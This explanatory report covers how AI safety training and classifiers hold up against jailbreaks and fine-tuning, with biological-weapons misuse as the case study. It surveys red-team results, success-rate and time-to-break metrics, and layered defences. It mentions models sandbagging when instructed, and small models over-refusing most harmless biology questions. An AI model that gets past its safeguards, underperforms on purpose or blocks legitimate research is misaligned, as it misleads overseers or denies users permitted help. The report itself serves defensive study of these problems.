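# How well AI safety training withstands misuse, and the comparison with dual-use research in biology

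## What safety training does and why biology is the test case

Safety training is the stage of building an AI language model in which the developer teaches it to decline harmful requests. It is much of the reason a chatbot will explain how vaccines work but decline to help someone grow a dangerous virus. Refusing is a learned behaviour added to what the model learned earlier, so a model that refuses may still have the knowledge. People have found ways to get past refusals and ways to train them out of a model. The practical questions are how much effort that takes and what other barriers to misuse remain once it succeeds.

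The leading developers of language models treat help with biological weapons as the most severe misuse, worse than help with fraud, hacking or propaganda. Since 2025 they have built safeguards specifically against it. Biology is therefore a good test of how well safety training holds up.

### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights hold everything that training has produced. Someone with the file of weights and fairly ordinary software can run the model.

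Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most computing power. The developer gathers text from across the internet, cleans it, and trains the network to predict how passages continue. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make similar predictions more accurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

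*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that the training text of large language models (LLMs) includes scientific papers, books and online discussions of biology. A model therefore learns genetic engineering and virology without anyone setting out to teach them. Some developers now try data filtering, which removes hazardous material before pretraining so that the model never learns it.

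Pretraining produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions in the same style. A second, much smaller round of training turns it into an assistant. The developer shows it examples of good answers, then has people rate the answers it produces and adjusts its weights to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Researchers call the rating step reinforcement learning from human feedback.

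Safety training uses the same tools. Some of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, and raters mark down answers that give dangerous help. Developers also search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train on those. The model generalises from these cases rather than following code that forbids particular topics. This is a weakness because human ratings measure good behaviour only roughly, and developers can train directly only against failures that someone has already found.

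Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. A developer might fine-tune a general model on radiology images to make it better at reading scans, for a small fraction of what the original training cost. Fine-tuning can also be misused. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in its weights, like everything else it has learned, so a person who can change the weights may be able to weaken that tendency.

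Developers often add a classifier to the products the public uses. This is a separate model or component that scores requests or answers and can block them. When a user gets no help with a biology question, the main model may have refused or a classifier may have blocked the request or answer. The two look much alike to the user, but a developer can tighten or loosen a classifier without retraining the main model.

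### Hosted and open-weight models

With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights and users reach the model over the internet, through an app or their own software. The developer can therefore run classifiers on the traffic, look for patterns of abuse, close accounts, and roll out fixes to every user at once. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights.

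Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Examples include Llama 4 from Meta and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In August 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its first open-weight models since 2019. Most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or training code, so their models usually aren't fully open source, though people often call them that.

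Publishing a model's weights does a lot of good. Researchers can study the model directly, a small firm can adapt it to a language that large companies neglect, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to anyone else. But nobody can monitor what people do with a model on their own machines, and the developer cannot take it back. If a hosting site deletes its copy, that is a real obstacle to casual misuse, but anyone who saved the file still has it.

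The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models, based on evidence up to December 2025. The weights of hosted models might also leak. A thief who copied them could do whatever the user of an open-weight model can do, probably with a more capable model. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed.

### Dual use

Something is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Botulinum toxin, for example, is among the most poisonous substances known, but doctors inject tiny doses of it to calm muscle spasms. An explanation of how it acts on nerves belongs in pharmacology textbooks but could also interest someone planning to poison people.

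Questions can be dual use as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of asking a chatbot to explain the main weaknesses in national plans for responding to biological threats. A student, a civil servant or an attacker might ask this in the same words, and the model usually has little else to judge by.

Laboratory work raises the same problem in a harder form. Research into a new vaccine can look a lot like making a weapon, as Anthropic stressed to the New York Times (Engadget, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*). A developer that blocks everything suspicious will also block a good many legitimate scientists, which is known as over-refusal. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the biology blocks on one of its top models by about 85% to reduce false alarms,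 but continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

Developers could handle the overlap with three levels of access instead of a single cutoff. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, the biosecurity group SecureBio (2026) describes a test of 542 biology questions that experts sorted by risk. SecureBio argues that developers should restrict a narrow set of the most dangerous topics for everyone, open a middle band to verified researchers, and leave the rest of biology, including harmless questions close to the boundary, available to all.

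### Why developers put biology first

Anthropic's argument begins with the size of the possible harm. Most weapons do their damage where they are used, but an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will manage severe risks, and by Anthropic's count, every framework published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. Google's framework groups biology with chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) places that group among the four areas where severe harm seems most likely.

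A developer that stopped its model from answering questions about biology would lose much of what makes the model valuable to science. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Steph Guerra, lead author of a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that some of the technology now helping to find new drugs could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

The last reason biology is the test case is that an attack might take very few people. In the past the largest biological weapons programmes belonged to states, above all the Soviet Union. Terrorists, apocalyptic groups and lone individuals have also tried to carry out biological attacks, but with little success. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes this to the complexity of the work (CNAS, 2024). If complexity has been the main protection, a tool that makes complex work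 easier deserves attention even when it offers nothing new to an expert. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that it expected its coming models to raise the risk most in the hands of people with little or no scientific training (Fortune, 2025).

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The experts worried most about less-skilled actors, and feared pandemics more than chemical attacks. The survey records informed opinion, so it cannot show that the risk has risen.

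The case for putting biology first rests more on how bad the worst outcome would be than on a record of harm. There is already strong evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real hacking attacks, but little evidence of harm in biology. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that in September 2026 Anthropic called biological misuse one of the "most serious risks" and described five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. The company did not read the five cases as a sign of imminent danger. A year earlier, it had classed biological misuse as a low-probability, high-impact scenario and acknowledged that its staff disagree about the size of the risk.

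### What stands between an answer and a weapon

A person trying to make a biological weapon needs information, materials, equipment, practical skill and time. A language model supplies mainly the information. Some experts quoted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* argue that novices still face serious obstacles in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complicated procedures.

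Practical skill is the most debated barrier. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which practitioners have trouble putting into words. Anthropic mentions the faint visual cues an experienced scientist uses to judge how a reaction is going, and the steps that everyone in a laboratory knows but that written protocols leave out. A website cannot help much with these, but a model can answer follow-up questions during the work, and there is evidence that models supply at least some tacit knowledge. Controlled trials have so far given mixed results on how much this helps beginners do real laboratory work.

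Time matters too, because experiments fail and a written plan does not show whether its author would persist through months of failure. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that AI shortens work that once took years of specialised expertise and costly laboratories. Guerra, by contrast, told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", but stressed how fast the capabilities are advancing. Both could be right if AI has sped up parts of the work without yet removing the other obstacles.

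Because there are several barriers, defenders can also act at several points. RAND's nine proposed measures include managing access to sensitive information, disrupting access to materials, watching for signs of misuse and deterring people from trying. A model's refusals help manage access to sensitive information. An attacker who gets past them still faces the other barriers, though as each barrier weakens, protection depends more on the rest.

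### The safeguards of late 2026

In late 2026, language models do work at the frontier of several sciences. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. Leading developers now apply special safeguards for biology on top of ordinary safety training.

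Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began adding stronger safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, although none had shown that its model would enable a novice to build a weapon. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people with a basic scientific education. OpenAI applied the safeguards for its "High" capability level to ChatGPT Agent and a version of GPT-5, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that they were needed. Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

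Anthropic's current models show the gap between how a model behaves and the knowledge it contains. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, but much of what the public cannot get from it is still in the model. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. This is an example of verified access, in which a developer gives fuller capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

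### How a safeguard can fail

A user can get around safety training with a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights. The developer of a hosted model can defend against jailbreaks by retraining the model, placing classifiers around it and suspending the user's account. Developers have made jailbreaks harder to find but have not eliminated them.

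Someone may instead alter the model. This is mainly a problem with open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them until the refusals weaken or disappear, and classifiers and account bans can't stop someone running the model on a private computer. Researchers call a safeguard's ability to survive such deliberate changes tamper resistance. It is much harder to achieve than resistance to cleverly worded questions, because the attacker has the whole model to work on and as much time as they like.

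A user may also switch to another model. If that model is capable enough and less well guarded, the first model's safeguard does not prevent the misuse, even though it worked as intended. No single developer can solve this by improving its own safety training. The danger of a new release also depends partly on what people can already download, so researchers often ask about marginal risk, meaning how much a model's release adds to the risk that exists without it. A known flaw of this measure is that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, can together add a lot.

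## Refusals and how well they withstand jailbreaks

A model refuses when it receives a request and its answer withholds the help the user asked for. This definition covers only behaviour, and other failures to help can look the same to the user. The model may lack the information because its training data never covered the topic, or it may have the relevant facts but be unable to combine them into a plan that works. A classifier may also have blocked the exchange when the model would have answered.

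A model may fail to help with a harmful request because it refuses, because it lacks the knowledge, or because a classifier blocks the exchange. Anyone judging a safeguard needs to know which of these happened, since a jailbreak can undo a refusal but cannot supply missing knowledge, and a classifier is a further obstacle that the attacker has to get past. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, distinguishes blocks by the developer's interface from refusals by the model.

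To tell refusal from ignorance, testers can put the same questions to a similarly capable model that has no safeguards. If that model answers well, the refusing model probably has the knowledge too. But a model could also answer badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on two years of government tests of more than 30 leading systems, found that some models can sandbag when told to. An automated search of more than 2,700 test transcripts found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging without being told to.

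### Why a learned refusal can fail

A model learns to refuse from a limited set of examples, and nobody specifies which other requests should count as similar. The pattern it learns for separating harmful requests from harmless ones may fit the developer's intention well on familiar requests but poorly on unusual ones.

Any machine learning system can do worse on inputs that differ from its training data. For example, a program that spots tumours in one hospital's scans may do worse on scans from another hospital's machine. Refusals are more vulnerable to this problem for two reasons. The model learned biology from a far larger and more varied body of text than the developer used to teach it to refuse, so a question can draw on that knowledge without resembling anything in the safety training. Users may also be deliberately searching for requests that the model fails to refuse.

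Models can also learn to refuse based on something other than danger. DeLeeuw (2026), in *BioRefusalAudit*, asked small open-weight models about psilocybin, the compound in hallucinogenic mushrooms, which is illegal under US federal law but is not a biological weapon. Google's Gemma 2 refused between a quarter and a half of the questions about growing the mushrooms, but none of the questions that came close to real biological hazards. DeLeeuw suggests that refusals in some models follow what is illegal or taboo more than what is dangerous. The evidence is weak, because each figure rests on three or four questions and Meta's Llama 3.2 showed no such pattern.

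### Shallow and deep refusals

Researchers call a refusal shallow if safety training has changed little beyond the wording of the answer and has left intact the processing that would produce the harmful content. In a deep refusal, training has changed that processing too, so a modest change to the input should not bring the content back. DeLeeuw takes the idea from a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, who argued that safety training often affects only the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer.

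Shallow and deep refusals can read exactly the same. BioRefusalAudit is an attempt to tell them apart by comparing what a model wrote with what was going on inside it. Automated judges first score how far an answer refuses, complies, partly complies, hedges or evades. That gives a list of five numbers, *s*. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, then shows which features were active while the model wrote. DeLeeuw groups these into five categories (biology content, hazard-related vocabulary, refusal, hedging and signs associated with deception), which gives a second list, *f*. A grid of weights, *T*, translates the judges' scores into the internal pattern one would expect if the answer were what it appears to be. The divergence score is

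D = 1 − cos(f, Tᵀs)

The cosine measures how closely the directions of the expected and actual patterns match. D is 0 when they match and can rise to 2 as they diverge. A refusal with a low D counts as deep. If hazard-related features stay active while the model declines, D is high and the refusal counts as shallow. In one run of 100 explicit questions close to biological hazards, Gemma 2 refused 67, and DeLeeuw's method flagged 39 of those refusals because hazard features were still active.

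There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. DeLeeuw built the system at a weekend hackathon, on consumer hardware, and looked inside only two small Gemma models. The main test set had 75 prompts, and DeLeeuw fitted *T* on the same prompts the system then scored. Fitting it on differently phrased prompts reversed the ordering of harmless and hazardous questions, a serious failure for a measure. The feature labels are also doubtful. "Refusal" features were active on 82 of 100 harmless biology questions, although the model answered most of them. DeLeeuw's explanation is that these features detect biology in general rather than hazard. They may simply be mislabeled, since many of the features turned out to track general technical vocabulary.

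Gemma 4 appeared to give the cleanest result, with D averaging 0.249 for refusals and 0.896 for compliant answers and no overlap between the two groups. But the judges' label is an input to D, so D would separate the groups even if the model's internal activity were identical in both. The tiny spread of scores within each group is consistent with the label producing the separation.

DeLeeuw's plainer observations hold up better. Gemma 4 refused 65 of the 75 prompts under one technical setting and none of the same prompts under another. That difference is enough to call the refusal shallow without looking inside the model. Two other small models, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3-mini, refused 95% of the questions near real hazards and would score very well on a test of harmful requests alone, but they also refused 83% and 87% of the harmless questions. All five models are far smaller than the leading hosted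 systems, so the study shows how a refusal can be shallow but not how common this is in frontier models.

### How researchers measure resistance

Most research on jailbreaks measures how well refusals withstand attacks, without addressing the question of depth. The most common measure is the success rate, the share of attacks that get a prohibited answer. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports this rate for biological weapons across 54 models, as the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The rate is 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model with a report dated November 2026.

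Whether a 6.2% success rate is low depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 11 tries. Real attempts are not independent, because a defence that stops one attack tends to stop similar ones, and the developer of a hosted model may close the account long before the eleventh try. The success rate also depends on which attacks the testers chose. Testing with old attacks makes a model look more robust than it is if its developer has already trained against them.

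Testers can instead record how long an expert needs to find an attack that works, or what the effort costs. This is closer to what a defender wants to know, but it varies with the expert's skill, prior knowledge and luck. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the AI Security Institute's team of simulated attackers, called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones. The time spent finding a jailbreak is also a poor guide to how long the next user will need, because copying a published jailbreak may take minutes, at least until the developer fixes the problem.

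Getting a model to write one offensive sentence is weak evidence of whether it would support a long and dangerous project, which would take many exchanges. Davies's team therefore looks for universal jailbreaks, which work consistently across many harmful requests. These tests still cover only the requests on the testers' list. The Institute found that even within one area of misuse, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

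A jailbroken model may still give wrong, vague or incomplete answers. The Institute reports that its universal jailbreaks extract prohibited information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so the attacks do not seem to make the answers much worse. But the model without safeguards can also be wrong, and an answer that satisfies a specialist may be useless to a beginner. Judging the answers takes subject experts, and outsiders can seldom check the results because testers have to keep the questions and answers private.

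### What the AI Security Institute found

The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by December 2025. It often worked with the developers. Its tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, and the institute says it helped fix critical ones. Developers have since fixed some of these vulnerabilities, so the finding about every system applies to each one as it was when tested.

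The Institute's best-known figure comes from comparing two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier model, which then complied with 98% of the harmful biology requests. The later model took more than seven hours and a new, complex attack, after which it complied with 89%. Most accounts report a "40-fold" rise in the time required, since seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes.

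That is a real change, and Davies said he would have been very happy to hear of it six months earlier. But the multiple is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from one pair of models and the starting figure of 10 minutes reflects a known hole that the first developer had left open. If the testers had needed an hour to find a weakness of their own, the rise to seven hours would have been only sevenfold. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the rise as one "between model generations", but the Institute does not name the two models or their developers, so some of the gap could be a difference between companies instead of progress over time.

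There were large differences between companies and between topics in the Institute's other comparisons. All the times below are how long experts took to find a strong universal jailbreak.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
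| One model, a request outside biology against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| An open-weight model against a well-defended hosted model | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

Progress was narrow, since the model that took five hours to jailbreak on biology took only 10 minutes on another topic. The AI Security Institute explains that some protective components cover only one kind of misuse, and that a topic with few innocent uses is easier to defend without hindering ordinary users. Davies thinks this is why outsiders find the state of jailbreaking so hard to follow. A company can truthfully report strong protection, and within days people post embarrassing outputs on a topic that the protection never covered. The open-weight gap has a different cause, which is that attackers control the weights.

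The Institute found only a weak relationship between models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The data came from a public competition, run with Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some researchers had hoped that the problem would fade by itself as models became capable enough to recognise what a user was trying to do.

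R² measures how much of the variation in the models' resistance scores is accounted for by the straight line that best predicts resistance from capability. It is calculated by comparing the scores' squared distances from that line with their squared distances from the average. An R² of 1 would mean that every model sat exactly on the line, and an R² of 0 that the line predicted no better than the average. Here R² is 0.097, so the line accounts for slightly less than a tenth of the variation. The corresponding correlation is about 0.31, so more capable models did tend to resist a little better, but knowing a model's capability would not help much in guessing its resistance.

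The competition covered many kinds of harmful request and was not about biology. A low R² also cannot show what does make models resistant. The Institute attributes the gains mostly to effort and money, because the gains came after companies added new training methods and monitoring and searched harder for weaknesses. Its testers see that work closely and their explanation is plausible, but it does not come from the competition data.

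### Cisco's tests

In July 2026 the technology company Cisco got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026). The headline gave a success rate of 88%, which should be interpreted with caution.

The 88% figure matches the top score in Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which is not specifically about biology. Conley and Chang tested 15 hosted models from five companies on a broad mixture of harms that included hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. They sent 30,090 single prompts and made 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and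 attacks in longer conversations between 7.89% and 88.30%. The 88% is the result for one model, a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and is probably not a finding about bioweapons.

The report does establish that a test using single prompts can rank models wrongly. Single prompts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 2.74% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 24.68% of the time. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite instead fell from about 34% on single prompts to the lowest rate of any model in conversation. Settings also mattered, as the same Grok model's rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47% when its step-by-step reasoning mode was switched on.

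Conley and Chang cite an analysis by Ren and colleagues that may help explain the Institute's low R². Scores on fixed sets of attacks tend to rise with models' general capability, but resistance to attackers who adapt rises much less. A developer can therefore report steady improvement on a standard test while a patient human attacker notices little change.

Cisco tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would normally add, and it deliberately chose difficult prompts. The success rates for individual topics are imprecise. Most combinations of model and topic got only five attacks, so one more success raises the rate by 20 percentage points. Conley and Chang warn against reading their success rates as absolute rates of harm.

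The same warning applies even more strongly to biology. A tester records a success when the model gives an answer it should have withheld, whether that answer is a paragraph from a textbook or a serious contribution to a weapon. The success rate does not show whether the information was correct, whether a search engine would have found it just as fast, or whether the person asking could have used it. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a similar caution about its own compliance figures. Constantin's article also reports that biology experts judged some of ChatGPT's answers to users asking about poisons "dangerously accurate". Expert review is a better guide to danger than a success rate, though it is slower and harder to repeat across dozens of models.

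### Breakable, but at what price

Two days after Constantin's article, the research organisation FAR.AI published a result that appears to contradict it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

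One group reported that no model fully resisted, and another reported that two of the four held up. Both can be right, because getting some information about biological weapons out of a chatbot is easier than making it assist reliably with an attack. In any such test, a working jailbreak proves that the model can be broken, but a failed search shows only that these testers did not find a way with the time and money they had.

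It is a reasonable working assumption that every model can be broken, and the Institute's record up to the end of 2025 supports it. But this assumption is not enough to judge risk, because it doesn't distinguish a model that a known trick breaks in 10 minutes from one that takes a specialist a day of original work to break. Most people who might misuse a model are not specialists, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

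There is decent evidence that the best-defended hosted models now take more effort to jailbreak, at least in biology, and the same may be true in other areas. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of the newest ChatGPT. The non-biological request in the Institute's 2025 comparison took 10 minutes. These are single results on different models and perhaps quite different requests, so they suggest a trend but don't establish one.

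Attackers are improving as well. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does more of the work of finding jailbreaks, hours of expert labour will become a poorer guide to what an attack requires. Davies said that every advance by defenders had so far led his team to build more sophisticated attacks, and that developers were "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

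A bigger difficulty for the optimistic reading is that attackers can switch models. They can choose the model that is cheapest to break, as long as it is good enough for their purpose, so their costs can stay low even if the most careful companies make their models very expensive to break. In FAR.AI's test, the cost was under $300, assuming that either of the two weaker models would have been good enough.

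Strong defences on the most capable and widely used AI models can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get. The AI Security Institute borrows the term "adaptation buffer" for the time gained, which governments and others could use to strengthen rules and prepare defences. The Institute does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, and sooner or later someone will release an equally capable one with weaker protection.

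## Filters, monitoring and account controls around hosted models

A developer that keeps the weights can add defences around the model, so that getting past the model's own refusals is not enough to misuse it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes each layer of defence around the company's most capable models. These defences, which Anthropic calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, are meant to keep people with basic technical training from using the models to make known biological or chemical weapons.

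| Layer | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Read requests and answers as they pass, and block information needed to make a weapon |
| Offline monitoring | Search past conversations for jailbreaks in use |
| Access controls | Limit who may use a model without the classifiers |
| Bug bounty | Pay outside hackers to find jailbreaks and report them |
| Threat intelligence | Watch public sites and criminal markets for jailbreaks and leaked access keys |
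| Rapid response | Repair a weakness once someone has found it |
| Weight security | Stop thieves from copying the model and running it without safeguards |

Anthropic applies a lighter set of safeguards to its less capable models: usage rules, safety training, channels for reporting problems, and checks on customers' fine-tuning. To check fine-tuning, the company filters the customer's training data and automatically tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

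Anthropic designed its defences on the assumption that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, the defences don't have to stop every harmful answer, as long as they prevent dependable help. The company therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks that don't reduce the quality of the model's answers, and much less about jailbreaks that work only briefly or make the answers worse.

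Anthropic admits that it can't be confident about this, since someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that a single exchange could help a lot, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems. If he is right, occasional leaks matter much more than the company's argument assumes.

### Training a classifier from written rules

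*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's real-time layer. The "constitution" is a plain-language document that sets out which kinds of content to block and which to allow. A language model uses it to write many example requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers then vary the examples to cover more ways of saying the same thing. They add a large pool of ordinary harmless text and train the classifier to tell allowed content from content it should block.

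Developers can train a classifier on examples generated from a set of rules, since real conversations with people trying to build weapons are very rare. This also makes the classifier easier to update, because the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples when experts identify a new threat.

The 2025 system uses an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through. The input classifier reads the user's request, partly to catch attempts to get around the output classifier.

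Testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a model guarded by an early version of one filter system. None found a universal jailbreak that got it to answer most of the test questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model. A later version of the system increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of testing did not cover this more practical version.

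*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) made three changes. The output classifier now reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because some answers look harmless only when read alone. A classifier that uses little compute screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The system also uses probes, small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity. Probes need very little extra compute because the model produces that activity anyway.

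The saving from screening in two stages is easy to calculate. If the cheap classifier costs *a* per exchange, the expensive one costs *b*, and the first passes on a share *p* of the traffic, the average cost is

a + p × b

Suppose the first classifier screens all traffic and passes 5% of it to a second that needs 20 times as much computing. The average is then 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units, compared with 20 for running the second classifier on everything. The real system, with all its changes combined, needed about 40 times less computing than a single conversation-reading classifier applied to all traffic. It refused 0.05% of production traffic, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports strong protection against universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of attacks. OpenAI also screens in stages, starting with a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation is about biology.

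### Why most alarms are false

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which to block. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless users. A better classifier can catch more misuse while blocking fewer harmless users, but it usually costs more to run.

False alarms dominate because attackers are so rare. Take 10 million conversations about biology, of which 10 are dangerous. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It will catch 9 or 10 dangerous conversations and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that a flagged conversation is dangerous is

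(0.95 × 10) / (0.95 × 10 + 0.001 × 9,999,990) ≈ 0.00095

or about 1 in 1,050. Catching all 10 would barely change that figure. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold would raise it to about 1 in 106.

Reviewing 10,000 alarms at five minutes each would take a person more than 800 hours. A second automated check can reduce the number to review. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones, about 100 false alarms and 9 dangerous conversations remain, which is few enough for a person to read. However, the second check will sometimes clear a conversation that the first had rightly flagged.

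These odds affect what a developer can reasonably do about an alarm. If the developer blocks one answer, a harmless user is annoyed and perhaps loses an afternoon's work. If the developer closed an account or called the police because of a single alarm, the person affected would almost always be innocent.

At the published refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05%, 10 million conversations would produce 38,000 and 5,000 refusals. But those rates cover all traffic, most of it unrelated to biology, so a virologist will trigger the classifier far more often than the average user.

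The developer also has to decide which topics the classifier should cover. In February 2026 Anthropic's strong classifiers targeted known weapons and did not cover everything that might help a well-funded team design a new one. Broader blocking could slow useful research in the life sciences, and Anthropic was not sure that any way of bringing the risk very low would justify slowing that research.

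### Looking back over conversations

Real-time classifiers have to be quick because a user is waiting. A review that runs afterwards can use slower, more accurate models and look for patterns across many conversations or accounts. Anthropic planned such a review in 2025 to spot jailbreaks in use. By February 2026 it had made it a lower priority, saying the results were not actionable enough.

The company still watches its platforms for misuse and closes accounts. McPhillips reported that it closed several in September 2026 over possible weapons-related biology. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals, has a target of January 2027 for a system that can investigate misuse across many users with little or no human help. The system will start with cyberattacks.

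A company can review past conversations only if it has kept them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its most capable class of models for 30 days, even for businesses that had negotiated a guarantee that it would keep nothing. Anthropic says that it won't train new models on this data and that it logs every time an employee views it.

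Anthropic exempts some customers who legitimately need answers that its classifiers would block, after vetting them by hand. In February 2026 one large life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users, and a few hundred people elsewhere had exemptions. A separate product for US government users with security clearances also did not require the classifiers. Since November 2025 Anthropic has exempted only named employees who need it at large organisations, rather than the whole organisation. The change matters because exempt accounts are attractive targets for theft.

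### Paying people to find weaknesses

A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for reports of security flaws. Anthropic runs one through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside hackers. Approved participants get free access to a guarded model and eight biological questions that the classifiers should block. Payment rises with how broadly a jailbreak works, up to $45,000 for a new universal one. An average of more than 100 hackers a month took part between May 2025 and February 2026. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement, so the jailbreaks they report should stay private while Anthropic repairs them.

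A bounty for reporting jailbreaks works only if it pays better than the alternatives. Anthropic hires firms to look for jailbreaks on sale in criminal markets, partly because high prices there would suggest its bounty is too low. How quickly the company fixes a reported jailbreak depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how good the resulting answers are, and how much a fix would cost or inconvenience ordinary users.

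In 2025 Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Over a six-month project, that limit would still allow 18 to 36 days of access. The record was better than predicted. In February 2026 Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak since the classifiers went live the previous May. Hackers and outside testers had privately found some universal jailbreaks, and the company had fixed all but the most recent, though the repairs took longer than it had hoped.

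That record depends on how hard people looked, and a later result suggests that the hackers missed a good deal. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated attack system with its bug bounties from April to September. Both had attacked three generations of production classifiers using the same eight questions, giving 24 comparisons. The automated system matched the best human entry in one comparison and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

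Finding weaknesses quickly mostly helps the defender, because the company can then repair them quickly. But a month with few reports to the bounty programme is now weaker evidence that the classifiers are sound. Attackers can also automate their attempts, as the AI Security Institute showed in February, though the company running the service may notice them.

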